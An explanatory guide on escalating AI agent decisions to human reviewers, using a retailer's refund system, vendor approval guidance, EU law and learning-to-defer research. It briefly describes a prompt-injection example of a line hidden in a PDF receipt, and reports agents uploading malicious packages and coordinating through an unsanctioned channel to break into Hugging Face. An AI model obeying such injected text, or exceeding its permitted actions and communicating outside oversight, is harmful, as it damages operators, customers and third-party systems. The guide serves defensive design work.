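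Who bears the loss matters because the cost threshold reflects only the costs the operator included. If the retailer's system wrongly closes an account for fraud, the customer may lose store credit and years of order history, while the retailer loses one customer's business. If the retailer based the threshold on its own costs, it would accept too many of these errors.

The retailer might grade its agent's actions like this:

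| Action | Possible loss | Reversible? | Who bears it | Leaves the system? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | None | Nothing to reverse | Nobody | No | Act |
| Give $30 in store credit | Small | Until the customer spends it | Retailer | No | Act and keep a log |
| Refund $30 to a card | Small | Rarely | Retailer | Yes | Leave to the other triggers |
| Refund $4,000 to a card | Large | Rarely | Retailer | Yes | A person approves |
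| Close an account for fraud | Large | Partly | Customer | Yes | A person approves |
| Change a customer's bank details | Large | Not after a payment | Either | Yes | Block |

### Who should do the grading

The people who answer for the losses should write this table. The finance team can set the cutoff for refunds, customer service knows how closing an account affects a customer, and lawyers know which decisions the law restricts. An engineer can then turn the table into code that grades each case.

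Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against relying on a language model to grade cases instead of the table, even though a model could assess situations missing from the table. A model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent can be manipulated in the same ways. In an attack called prompt injection, for example, a customer could hide a line in a PDF receipt that tells any AI reading it to treat the claim as routine and low-value.

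AWS recommends that fixed logic make the final decision based on the type of action, the resource it affects, and signals such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies. A model's grade can be an input that the fixed logic checks. The simplest check is probably to let the model raise a grade but never lower it. The retailer's code should also take the price from its own order database, because a rule that reads the amount from the customer's message is as easy to fool as a model.

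The rule also needs to be enforced where the agent can't bypass it. AWS's reliability guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, puts the check at the gateway that an agent's actions pass through before they take effect. An article in Fortune (2026) proposes a similar check for agents that shop for people. The user approves a rule in advance, the agent carries a signed record of it, and the shop checks the purchase against that record at checkout. If the user has banned purchases, the payment stops there even if the agent has wider access to the account.

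### Approval rules for agents

The two AWS documents both sort actions into three tiers, but they start requiring approval at different levels of risk. The security guidance lets an agent read data freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. The reliability guidance lets the agent carry out low-risk, reversible actions alone, calls for notifying an operator about medium-risk ones, and requires approval only for those that are high-risk or irreversible. The retailer's $30 store credit would need a reviewer under the first but probably not under the second. An operator therefore can't simply copy a tier list and has to decide what counts as low risk in its own business.

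Agents that control a browser or a computer usually ask the user for permission. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers building such agents on Gemini models, describes a safety system that can mark a proposed action as allowed, needing confirmation or blocked. Its categories include payments, messages, new accounts, changes to health or financial records, and legal agreements. Google also suggests instructing the agent to do all the preparation and stop just before the irreversible step. To send money, the agent fills in the recipient and the amount, then asks before it clicks "Send". This timing also suits the retailer, because a reviewer can check the actual amount and account on the completed refund form.

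These confirmations still depend on the developer. Google lets developers switch off some of the categories. Its sample function for handling a confirmation prints a warning and then returns "CONTINUE", so a developer who copied it without adding a real prompt would approve every action automatically.

They also depend on the model if the model decides when to ask. OpenAI tested its agent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, so it failed to ask in about one case in twelve. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from the agent's mistakes by about 90%. Because that figure is so close to 92%, the estimate may assume that users catch nearly every mistake when asked to confirm an action.

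Microsoft's documentation for its computer-using agents warns customers not to treat requests for human review as a fail-safe. The requests depend on the model's probabilistic behaviour, so they can be missing when review is needed or appear when it isn't. A line of code that compares a refund with $800 doesn't have this problem, but it can enforce only the limits that someone thought to write.

### Decisions for which the law requires a person

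Some laws call for human involvement because of the type of decision, however accurate the model is. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions that EU or national law authorises with safeguards, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented.

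This article probably covers the automatic refusal of a loan but not of a $30 refund for a shirt. Even where a contract or consent permits automation, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention on request, give their side and contest the decision. The organisation doesn't have to review every case beforehand under this duty, but it needs reviewers for appeals as well as for the cases its triggers select.

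The EU may change the article, but the existing version applies until negotiations finish. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that a reform proposed by the European Commission would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text circulating among member states appeared to have dropped the change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should have its own position by February, and the two sides can negotiate only then.

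The EU AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

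Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. For other uses, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

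These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the stand-alone fields. A system already in use before the date that applies to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The retailer's refund system probably isn't high-risk. A recruiter that uses AI to reject job applicants should plan for the December 2027 date.

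### When the rule fills the queue with correct decisions

A stakes rule sends cases to reviewers regardless of how likely the model is to be wrong, so the model may have gotten most of them right. Suppose 80 requests a day are for more than $200, the model gets 99% of them right, and an error on one of them costs $250 on average. Reviewing all 80 would prevent 0.8 errors a day, saving $200. But that would leave only 20 of the 100 daily reviews for the retailer's confidence trigger, which might then catch 10 errors instead of 30. The 20 additional missed errors would cost $800.

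Broad categories send too many cases to reviewers. Every refund is a financial transaction, so following AWS's security guidance literally would send all 1,000 requests to a reviewer. Google's sample instruction requires confirmation before an agent logs in to an account, downloads a file or accepts a cookie banner, all of which are part of ordinary web tasks. AWS itself lists reviewing every action as a mistake, because tired reviewers start approving actions without looking at them.

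The obvious remedy is to shorten the list of cases that must go to a person. With the $800 cutoff worked out above, the rule might flag only five requests a day and leave 95 reviews for the other triggers. AWS also allows standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and the agent handles matching cases alone. The retailer could approve refunds of up to $300 for coats that the warehouse has scanned and found unworn. AWS advises limiting each approval to a specific action, making it easy to revoke, and never approving a whole type of operation without limits. If the retailer gave standing approval to all refunds, the rule would no longer send any of them to a person.

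A short list can't cover a harm nobody expected. That is one reason to keep the other triggers running on cases below the cutoff and to review a few of those cases at random. Random reviews would also help with customers who learn the cutoff and claim $790 to stay under it.

### Harm from many small actions

A rule that grades one action at a time can miss damage that builds up across thousands of them. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents flooded the software repository RubyGems with more than 2,000 malicious packages during an internal security evaluation in May 2026. In July, about 1,200 instances exchanged more than 70,000 messages through an unsanctioned channel and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Uploading a malicious package is serious on its own, so a good rule might have stopped the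 first one. But most of the messages would probably not have triggered a rule that graded each one separately.

The retailer's version is a fraud ring that makes 200 claims of $30, each far below the cutoff, which together cost $6,000. The retailer can limit running totals as well as single refunds, for example per customer, delivery address, bank account and hour. If refunds to one address pass $800 in a month, the next one goes to a person.

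An agent that can delegate work needs a limit on the whole job. Otherwise, if the limit is $800 per purchase, it could have ten other agents make a $500 purchase each. The proposal in Fortune requires any authority passed to another agent to keep the same task reference and stay within the original limit. But a total only limits the quantity someone chose to count, so the fraud ring could get around a per-address total by using 200 addresses.

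### Approval that is only a formality

A rule can guarantee that a person clicks "approve", but not that the person has thought about the case. The problem is especially awkward for legal duties. Ireland's privacy regulator, in Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention. A reviewer who approves everything unread changes how the process looks on paper and little else. (A later section covers whether reviewers notice errors, including an experiment on approvals in Claude Code.)

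Part of the remedy is to give reviewers the information they need to judge a case. AWS recommends showing them the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences, with the key factors highlighted so that they don't have to read raw logs. But the agent's reasoning may persuade a reviewer to accept a bad decision, so the retailer might show the order and courier records before the reasoning.

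The rule must also cover what happens if nobody answers. AWS suggests passing the case to a second reviewer after a time limit, then falling back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. Blocking a refund keeps an honest customer waiting for $4,000, so the retailer may prefer a short time limit and a manager on call.

Some actions are better blocked outright. OpenAI's agent was meant to refuse all stock trades and bank transactions, so that users couldn't carelessly approve them. But this relied on the model, which recognised and refused 94% of such high-risk tasks in a synthetic test. The retailer can do better by not giving its agent permission to change bank details. Customers would then have to contact staff to change them, which is slower but doesn't depend on the agent recognising a risky request.

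The retailer may also be able to lower the stakes by holding large refunds for 24 hours before paying them, so that it can cancel any that a later check shows to be wrong. The delay gives the courier time to update its records, and a reviewer who starts work at nine can still stop a refund that the system approved at midnight.

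## Learn from past cases when the person does better

The triggers described so far pick out requests that the model may get wrong, or where a mistake would be serious. They don't measure whether a reviewer would do any better. If a customer says a shirt arrived stained and sends one dark photo, the model may be guessing, but so will a reviewer who looks at the same photo.

Learning to defer means training a rule on past cases so that each new case goes to either the model or the person, whichever is more likely to get it right. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the approach with the example of a model that detects skin cancer. The model does badly on melanomas without pigment, so a confidence trigger would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

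### Compare the reviewer with the model

Let p be the chance that the model is right about a request and q the chance that a reviewer would be right about it. As before, a review costs c_l and an uncorrected error costs c_w, so acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. If the system escalates, the retailer pays for the review and for any mistake the reviewer makes, which comes to c_l + (1 − q) × c_w. Escalation is cheaper when

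q − p > c_l / c_w.

The retailer pays $4 for a review and $40 for an error, so it should escalate only if the reviewer's chance of being right (q) is more than 0.10 higher than the model's (p). Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that this rule is the best possible when reviews are free, which makes the required margin zero. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, added the cost of review. If reviewers are always right, q is 1 and the retailer's rule becomes the earlier threshold, p < 0.90.

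Suppose the model is equally unsure about two requests, one about a missing parcel and one about a stained shirt. The reviewer can phone the courier about the parcel but has only the photo of the shirt.

| | Missing parcel | Stained shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of being right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reviewer's chance of being right | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Expected cost if the system decides | $12.00 | $12.00 |
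| Expected cost if a reviewer decides | $4 + $2 = $6.00 | $4 + $11.20 = $15.20 |

A confidence threshold of 0.90 would send both to a reviewer, and the retailer would lose $3.20 on the shirt.

Suppose 200 requests a day have a confidence of 0.85, and so contain about 30 of the 50 errors. Half of the requests are about missing parcels, which reviewers get right 97% of the time, and half are stain claims, which they get right 87% of the time. A confidence trigger can't distinguish the two, so it fills the 100 review slots with about 50 of each and prevents 50 × 0.12 + 50 × 0.02, or 7 errors. Sending only the missing parcels prevents 12. The reviews cost $400 either way, so the retailer loses $120 a day with the confidence trigger and gains $80 a day by sending only the missing parcels.

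Both policies have the same catch rate, because about 15 errors reach a reviewer under each. When reviewers make mistakes, the retailer should instead count the errors that remain after review.

Reviewers' accuracy can also vary between groups of customers. Madras and colleagues point out that if a human decision-maker is biased against some group, a less biased model should keep more of that group's cases. They tested this with simulated decision-makers, because they had trouble getting data on real ones.

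### When a confidence threshold is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when the simpler rule does just as well. They studied pairs of models in which a small model passes difficult inputs to a larger one. Their result also applies when a person takes the larger model's place, because the derivation uses only the second decision-maker's chance of being right. They note that their setup is a special case of deferring to an expert.

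A confidence threshold is as good as the best rule if sorting the cases by p gives the same order as sorting them by p − q. This holds when the person is equally accurate on every case. If the retailer's reviewers are right about 95% of requests of every type, subtracting 0.95 from every p leaves the order unchanged. The cutoff falls from 0.90 to 0.85 because a review now helps less.

The requests the model is least confident about are still the best ones to escalate even if reviewers also find them harder, provided that reviewers' accuracy falls more slowly than the model's. If the model's accuracy p drops from 0.95 to 0.70 while the reviewers' accuracy q drops only from 0.99 to 0.90, the benefit of a review grows from 0.04 to 0.20.

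Jitkrittum and colleagues also identified three situations in which a confidence threshold does badly, and built an image-classification test for each.

Rules that account for the reviewer's strengths can help when the reviewer is a specialist. In one experiment, a general classifier could pass images to a second model that had trained on every dog picture in the collection but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. A threshold on the classifier's confidence also passed on images of other things, which the specialist handled worse than the generalist did. Rules that accounted for the specialist's strengths passed on mainly dogs and were more accurate. When the second model had trained on all the pictures, these rules gained almost nothing over the threshold. A retailer whose only Sunday reviewer came from the electronics department would also be relying on a specialist.

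Noisy labels cause a different problem. In one experiment, the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes had random labels, so neither model could learn those classes. The first model had low confidence on them, so the threshold sent them to the second model, using up the limited number of cases that could be passed on without improving the answers. When the second decision-maker is a person, the source of the noise matters. If clerks mislabelled the model's training data, a reviewer who never relied on those labels may still decide well. If the refund policy is so vague that two managers would rule differently, no answer is reliably right and a review achieves little.

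The third situation is distribution shift. The researchers trained both models on many images of common classes and few of rare ones, then tested them on equal numbers of each. The larger model did better on the rare classes, so a learned rule passed those images to it. The retailer would face the same problem if laptops went from 1% to 20% of its requests, because the model's confidence would still reflect the old mix.

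### Train the rule and the model together

An engineer who can retrain the model can teach it to decide requests and to escalate them at the same time. The goal is to minimise the number of errors left after review, but this is hard to do directly. A tiny change to the model's weights usually changes no decisions, so the error count doesn't show which way to adjust them. Engineers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that training can reduce in small steps. A surrogate is "consistent" if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the real count. Madras and colleagues trained the two parts together in 2017, using a loss that Mozannar and Sontag note isn't consistent.

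Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "escalate" as one more answer. The refund model would have three outputs, "approve", "refuse" and "escalate", with shares that add up to 1. For each past request, the loss is

−log(share of the correct answer) − r × log(share of "escalate"),

where r is 1 if the reviewer decided that request correctly and 0 if not. Suppose the shares are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the correct answer is "approve". The loss is 0.69 + 1.20, or about 1.90, if the reviewer was right, and 0.69 if the reviewer was wrong. Training can therefore reduce the loss by raising the share of "escalate" only on requests like those that reviewers got right.

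Over many similar requests, the loss is lowest when the three shares are proportional to the chance that "approve" is correct, the chance that "refuse" is correct, and q. For the missing parcel these are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.95. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.36, 0.15 and 0.49, and the system escalates because the third share is the largest. For the stained shirt the shares are 0.41, 0.17 and 0.42, so the system narrowly escalates that too, because this version of the loss has no penalty for a review. Mozannar and Sontag also give a general version that allows a penalty for each action. With a penalty of 0.10 for a review, the system would decide about the shirt itself.

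Joint training helps most when the model is too simple to classify every case well. In an example from the same paper, the model can separate two classes only with a straight line, and the data contains two groups of cases. An expert classifies the larger group perfectly. When the model is trained alone, its line is fitted to both groups and separates the classes well in neither. Joint training instead sends the larger group to the expert and fits the line to the smaller one.

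However, the model may become poor at the cases it is trained to pass on. If half the reviewers are ill, the retailer will need the model to decide requests it has barely learned to handle. Madras and colleagues suggest preventing the deferral part's training signal from altering the classifier. This keeps the classifier useful by itself but gives up some of the benefit of specialising.

### Add a rule to a model that can't change

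A retailer that rents its model from a vendor can train a separate escalation rule afterwards. It takes past requests that both the model and a reviewer decided, and scores each one +1 if only the reviewer was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. It then trains a small model to predict this score for new requests, and escalates any request with a predicted score above 0.10. This is one of three versions that Jitkrittum and colleagues tested. Their rule used only the first model's output probabilities, but the retailer can add the product line, the amount and the type of complaint.

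Most past requests reveal little about when reviewers do better than the model, because both were right or both were wrong. Suppose the model got 50 of 1,000 requests wrong, and reviewers were right about 40 of those 50 and wrong about 30 of the other 950. Then 40 requests score +1, 30 score −1 and 930 score 0. A flexible rule can easily memorise the 70 that don't score 0 without learning anything general. In one of the dog tests, a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units did well on its training data and failed on new images. The retailer could start with a table of the model's and the reviewers' accuracy for four or five types of request, and escalate the types where the reviewers are furthest ahead.

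The rule may also find no pattern in the reviewers' mistakes. Its best estimate of their accuracy on each case is then their average accuracy, so the rule becomes a needlessly complicated confidence threshold.

How the retailer collects the data matters as much as the method. The right answers must come from something other than the reviewer's decision, such as a courier investigation, or the reviewer will appear to be right every time. As in the test of the confidence score, the sample must include requests that nobody escalated. Reviewers should decide without seeing the model's answer, since it may influence them (a later section covers how people react to AI advice).

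### Predict when doctors will disagree

Some cases are hard for people too, and a model can learn to recognise them from the input. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues did this with photographs of the retina in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2019). Doctors grade these photographs from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. Most of the photographs had been graded one to three times, and doctors disagreed on more than 20% of them about whether the patient needed a specialist.

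The researchers measured disagreement as the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image would differ. If three doctors give grades of 1, 1 and 3, the score is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)², or about 0.44. They compared two ways of predicting this score. The indirect way is to train a classifier to predict the distribution of doctors' grades, then calculate the disagreement from it. The direct way is to train a model to predict the disagreement itself.

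The indirect way has a built-in bias, because doctors have information that the model doesn't, such as the patient's history. For example, two equally common kinds of patient might have identical-looking photographs but different histories, so that every doctor refers the first kind and no doctor refers the second. Doctors never disagree about any of these patients, but the classifier can't tell the two kinds apart. It predicts that half of the grades will be "refer", which gives a calculated disagreement of 0.5, the highest possible value with two options. A model trained on the disagreement itself would predict zero, because the disagreement for each of these patients in its training data would be zero.

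The proof generalises this example. The correct prediction for an image is the average disagreement over all the patients who could have produced it. The classifier route averages the grades first, then calculates the disagreement of that average. The disagreement score is a concave function (its graph bends downwards), so its value at an average is never lower than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). The classifier route therefore overestimates disagreement. The error equals the variance, summed over the grades, of the probabilities that doctors would give if they saw everything. In the example above, that is 0.25 + 0.25, the full 0.5.

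A constant overestimate wouldn't change how cases rank, but a second example from the paper shows that the ranking can disappear completely. Each case is a number drawn from one of two equally common Gaussians, centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Doctors see the number and judge which Gaussian it came from, but the model gets the number without its sign. When the model gets a 2, the doctors could have seen 2 or −2, so both Gaussians are equally likely. The same is true for every other value, so the classifier route gives every case a disagreement of 0.5. The true disagreement is 0.5 at 0, about 0.21 at 1 or −1, and about 0.04 at 2 or −2. A model that predicts disagreement directly can learn these differences, because the sign doesn't affect how much doctors disagree.

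The direct models also did better on the retinal photographs, though by a smaller margin. The table shows the best AUROC for each approach, in per cent.

| What the model had to identify | Classifier route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Images with widely spread grades | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| Images on which doctors' grades differ | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Images where the doctors' majority grade differs from a later consensus | 79.0% | 81.0% |

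For the last row, three doctors discussed each image and agreed on a grade. This test is closest to what an operator wants to know, because two doctors can agree and both be wrong. Hidden information may not be the only reason for the gap. Raghu and colleagues also blurred ordinary images and made the labels noisier as the blur increased. Nothing was hidden from the model, but the direct route still did better on one collection, 88.0% to 75.8%.

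If doctors often disagree about an image, any single doctor is less likely to be right about it, so q is low. A prediction of disagreement is therefore not a reason to send a case to one reviewer. Raghu and colleagues intended their score to select patients for a second opinion, which adds a doctor to a case that already has one. If the retailer's reviewers keep disagreeing about stain claims, sending more of those claims to a single reviewer will help little, and asking customers for a better photo would probably help more.

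### Learn from scores and past opinions

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, describes CoDoC, a system that does not use the image. For each past case, CoDoC needs the diagnostic AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome, for instance from a biopsy. For a new case, it needs only the AI's score.

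CoDoC estimates, at each score, how much more accurate the clinicians would be than the AI. It defers to them wherever this "advantage function" is positive, typically in a band of middling scores. Few patients have cancer, so the estimate at any one score rests on very few cases, and CoDoC smooths it using data from nearby scores. On a dataset with only a few dozen cancers, this method worked better than searching for the best pair of thresholds. On large datasets, the two methods gave almost the same results.

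The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists read each image and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues report that, compared with this procedure, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and cut radiologists' readings by 66%, from 2.1 per woman to 0.7. The specificities in the preprint imply a smaller reduction in false positives of about 20%, from 3.9% of women without cancer to 3.1%.

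In a US dataset with a different AI, CoDoC correctly cleared 90.9% of women without cancer, while radiologists cleared 84.5%. Both found 96.7% of the cancers, but the test set had only about 30 of them.

CoDoC didn't always help. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, it improved three of five commercial systems for tuberculosis screening but made no difference to the two most accurate ones. To check whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers allowed up to ten separate bands of scores and trained the rule on the same cases they tested it on. Even then, it hardly beat the AI alone. The retailer can run the same check on its own data in an afternoon. If a rule trained on the test cases saves nothing, one trained on separate cases won't either.

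All of these results are retrospective. The radiologists had given their opinions years earlier, in ordinary practice, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between those opinions and the AI's. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe the work as theoretical and say it did not take place in real clinics. Radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were getting only those an AI had handed over.

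CoDoC uses data on how often clinicians were right, but it can't separate two cases with the same score, so it would treat the missing parcel and the stained shirt alike. The disagreement predictor could separate them because it takes the case itself as input, but it doesn't learn whether the AI or the doctor is more accurate. The retailer's simple table combines the useful parts of both methods by listing the AI's and the person's accuracy for each type of request.

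### Estimate the model's chances before it answers

An operator with access to a language model's internals can estimate p before the model writes anything. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right from its internal state just after it had read the question. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only the words of the question. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, averaged over three sets of maths problems.

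| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC of the probe | AUROC from the words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The probe got worse as the model reasoned more, perhaps because success depends increasingly on what happens during the reasoning. Some of the decline may be noise, since one of the three sets has just 30 problems and the model got only two of them wrong at high effort. But a separate test on 2,975 competition problems showed the same trend. A more flexible probe recovered much of the loss at high effort in the first test (0.76), but did far worse than the simple probe in the second.

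The competition problems also came with difficulty ratings based on how secondary-school students had done. Probes predicted these ratings much better than they predicted the model's own success rate. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in ranking, they scored 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success. As the model reasoned longer, the problems the probe predicted it would fail had less and less in common with the ones students found hard.

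This matters for escalation because a case is worth sending to a person when it is hard for the model and easier for the person. In principle, an operator could train one probe to estimate p and a second to estimate q from the same internal state. The second probe would have to learn from the retailer's own reviewers, because their mistakes are unlikely to resemble those of students in a maths competition. The researchers did not train such a pair. They used their probes to choose between models, and on one set of problems they matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

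### Find cases that are easy for people and hard for models

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked for such cases directly. Eight people and 17 open language models had rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from how good the summary is, how strict the rater is and which of the four qualities is being rated. They called a judgement hard for a group if that group's ratings were unusually far from the predictions.

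People and models often had trouble with different judgements. The models had difficulty checking consistency with the article in 74.7% of cases, compared with 50.8% for people. People had difficulty judging coherence in 57.3% of cases, compared with 34.8% for the models. Overall, about 23% of the judgements were easy for people and hard for models.

A simple classifier could partly predict these cases from the text, with an AUROC of 0.63 overall and 0.72 for relevance. It used the words, the lengths of the article and summary, how much the summary compressed the article, and the number of sentences, digits and negations. For consistency, the most important features included article length and the number of digits, sentences and negations, perhaps because figures and words like "not" have to be checked against the source one at a time.

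An AUROC of 0.63 is too weak to base an escalation policy on, and "hard" here means that ratings were erratic, not necessarily wrong. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Still, the features take very little compute. The retailer could count the digits and negations in each customer's message, add the counts to its table or separate rule, and keep them if they help on held-out requests. A message such as "I didn't return two of the three shirts, only the blue one" may well be easier for a reviewer than for a weak model.

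### Choose the reviewer and the information together

A reviewer's chance of being right depends on what they see, and information costs money. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that choose both who handles a case and what information to buy for them, before seeing that information. The best choice is the combination with the lowest expected total cost. Suppose the retailer can also use a senior reviewer for $8 and buy a courier's report for $2.

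| Who decides | Chance of being right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 0.70 | $12.00 |
| Junior reviewer | 0.80 | $4 + $8.00 = $12.00 |
| Junior reviewer with the report | 0.95 | $4 + $2 + $2.00 = $8.00 |
| Senior reviewer | 0.93 | $8 + $2.80 = $10.80 |
| Senior reviewer with the report | 0.96 | $8 + $2 + $1.60 = $11.60 |

The retailer should use the senior reviewer if there is no report, but the junior reviewer is the better choice if there is one, because the report corrects many of the junior's mistakes and few of the senior's.

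Montreuil and colleagues prove that training one rule to pick the expert and another to pick the advice that expert receives, with their losses multiplied together, can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. Training on the multiplied loss leads to the second expert instead, because that loss also counts the 0.90 option, which nobody would choose.

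Their own method estimates how often each combination fails when a reference expert succeeds, and how often it fails when that expert fails. Suppose the reference expert fails on 20% of cases, and a combination fails on 10% of the cases the expert gets right and 60% of those the expert gets wrong. The combination then fails on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%, of all cases. Every past record shows whether the reference expert was right, so records without the expensive information still contribute. In most of their comparisons at a fixed budget, buying some of the information for more records worked better than buying all of it for fewer. The retailer could similarly order courier reports for a random part of its sample.

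### What data each method needs

The methods differ a great deal in what an operator has to collect.

| Method | What it reads in a new case | What it needs from past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training (Mozannar and Sontag) | The case | The right answer and a person's decision, plus the ability to retrain the model |
| Separate rule (Jitkrittum and colleagues) | The model's output probabilities | The right answer and both decisions |
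| Disagreement prediction (Raghu and colleagues) | The case | At least two people's decisions, but no right answer |
| CoDoC (Dvijotham and colleagues) | The AI's score | The score, a person's decision and the right answer |
| Pre-answer probe (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | The model's internal state | Right answers and repeated runs of the model |
| Text features (Cong and colleagues) | The text | Ratings of the same cases by several people and several models |
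| Choice of reviewer and information (Montreuil and colleagues) | The case | The right answer, every expert's unaided decision and some of the paid information |

CoDoC is the least demanding of the methods that compare a person with the model. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that a few hundred examples are typically enough. The requirement in the last row is easy to meet if the experts are other models, which can decide every past case overnight, but hard to meet if they are people.

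The retailer already has 1,000 requests with known answers and the model's decisions on them. To compare its reviewers with the model, it needs only a decision on each request from an ordinary reviewer working at normal speed and without seeing the model's answer. At $4 each, that costs another $4,000. The retailer should keep the two sets of decisions separate. When the vendor replaces the model, the retailer can run the new one on the same requests and reuse the reviewers' decisions.

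### When reviewers change

Every rule in this section assumes that reviewers will do as well on future cases as they did on past ones. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rule that learned from their average performance would send them too few cases in the early morning and too many in the late morning.

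Suppose the retailer's model has an 80% chance of being right about a missing parcel. A fresh reviewer is right 95% of the time, and that improvement of 15 percentage points is worth the $4 review. If the same reviewer's accuracy drops to 85% by noon, the improvement is 5 points and the review loses money.

Mou and colleagues let q change over time. Their rule depends on both the case and whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right. It tracks those decisions with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. They report that it consistently did better than a rule that did not account for time, in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The reviewers were simulated, although for the photographs the researchers copied the changes in accuracy from real annotators.

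Such a rule can measure a reviewer's performance only on the cases it sends to that reviewer. If it stops sending cases to someone who had a bad hour, it gets no evidence that the person has recovered. The right answers may also arrive late. A retailer might not learn for three weeks that a "lost" parcel had been delivered, which is too late to notice that a reviewer was tired.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) deals with the missing feedback by making some choices at random. Its method also handles experts who come and go, whereas earlier methods assumed a fixed pool. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule of the same simple type. In the general guarantee, the gap shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it can take eight times as many cases. Random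 choices also cause some errors. The retailer should therefore randomise only by sending a few extra requests to reviewers, and should never let the system decide a $4,000 refund as an experiment.

New staff may be less of a problem than tired staff. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on UK radiologists whose opinions it hadn't learned from, and it improved on every one of them in sensitivity, specificity or both. But those radiologists all worked in the same screening programme, with similar training and the same guidelines. A retailer that moves its reviews to an outside contractor can't assume the new reviewers will be as similar to the old ones, so it should have them decide a few hundred of the stored requests before it relies on the old rule.

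## Compare triggers on recorded failures

Low confidence, an unfamiliar product, a courier record that contradicts the customer, a large refund and a learned rule could each fill the retailer's 100 daily reviews alone. To choose among these triggers, the retailer can replay past requests and count the errors each one would have caught.

### Count what each trigger adds

The comparison has four steps:

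1. Collect requests whose right answers are known, including requests that nobody escalated.
2. Fix the number of reviews at what the reviewers can really do.
3. Rank the requests by each trigger and mark the ones it would send to a person.
4. Count the errors among the marked requests.

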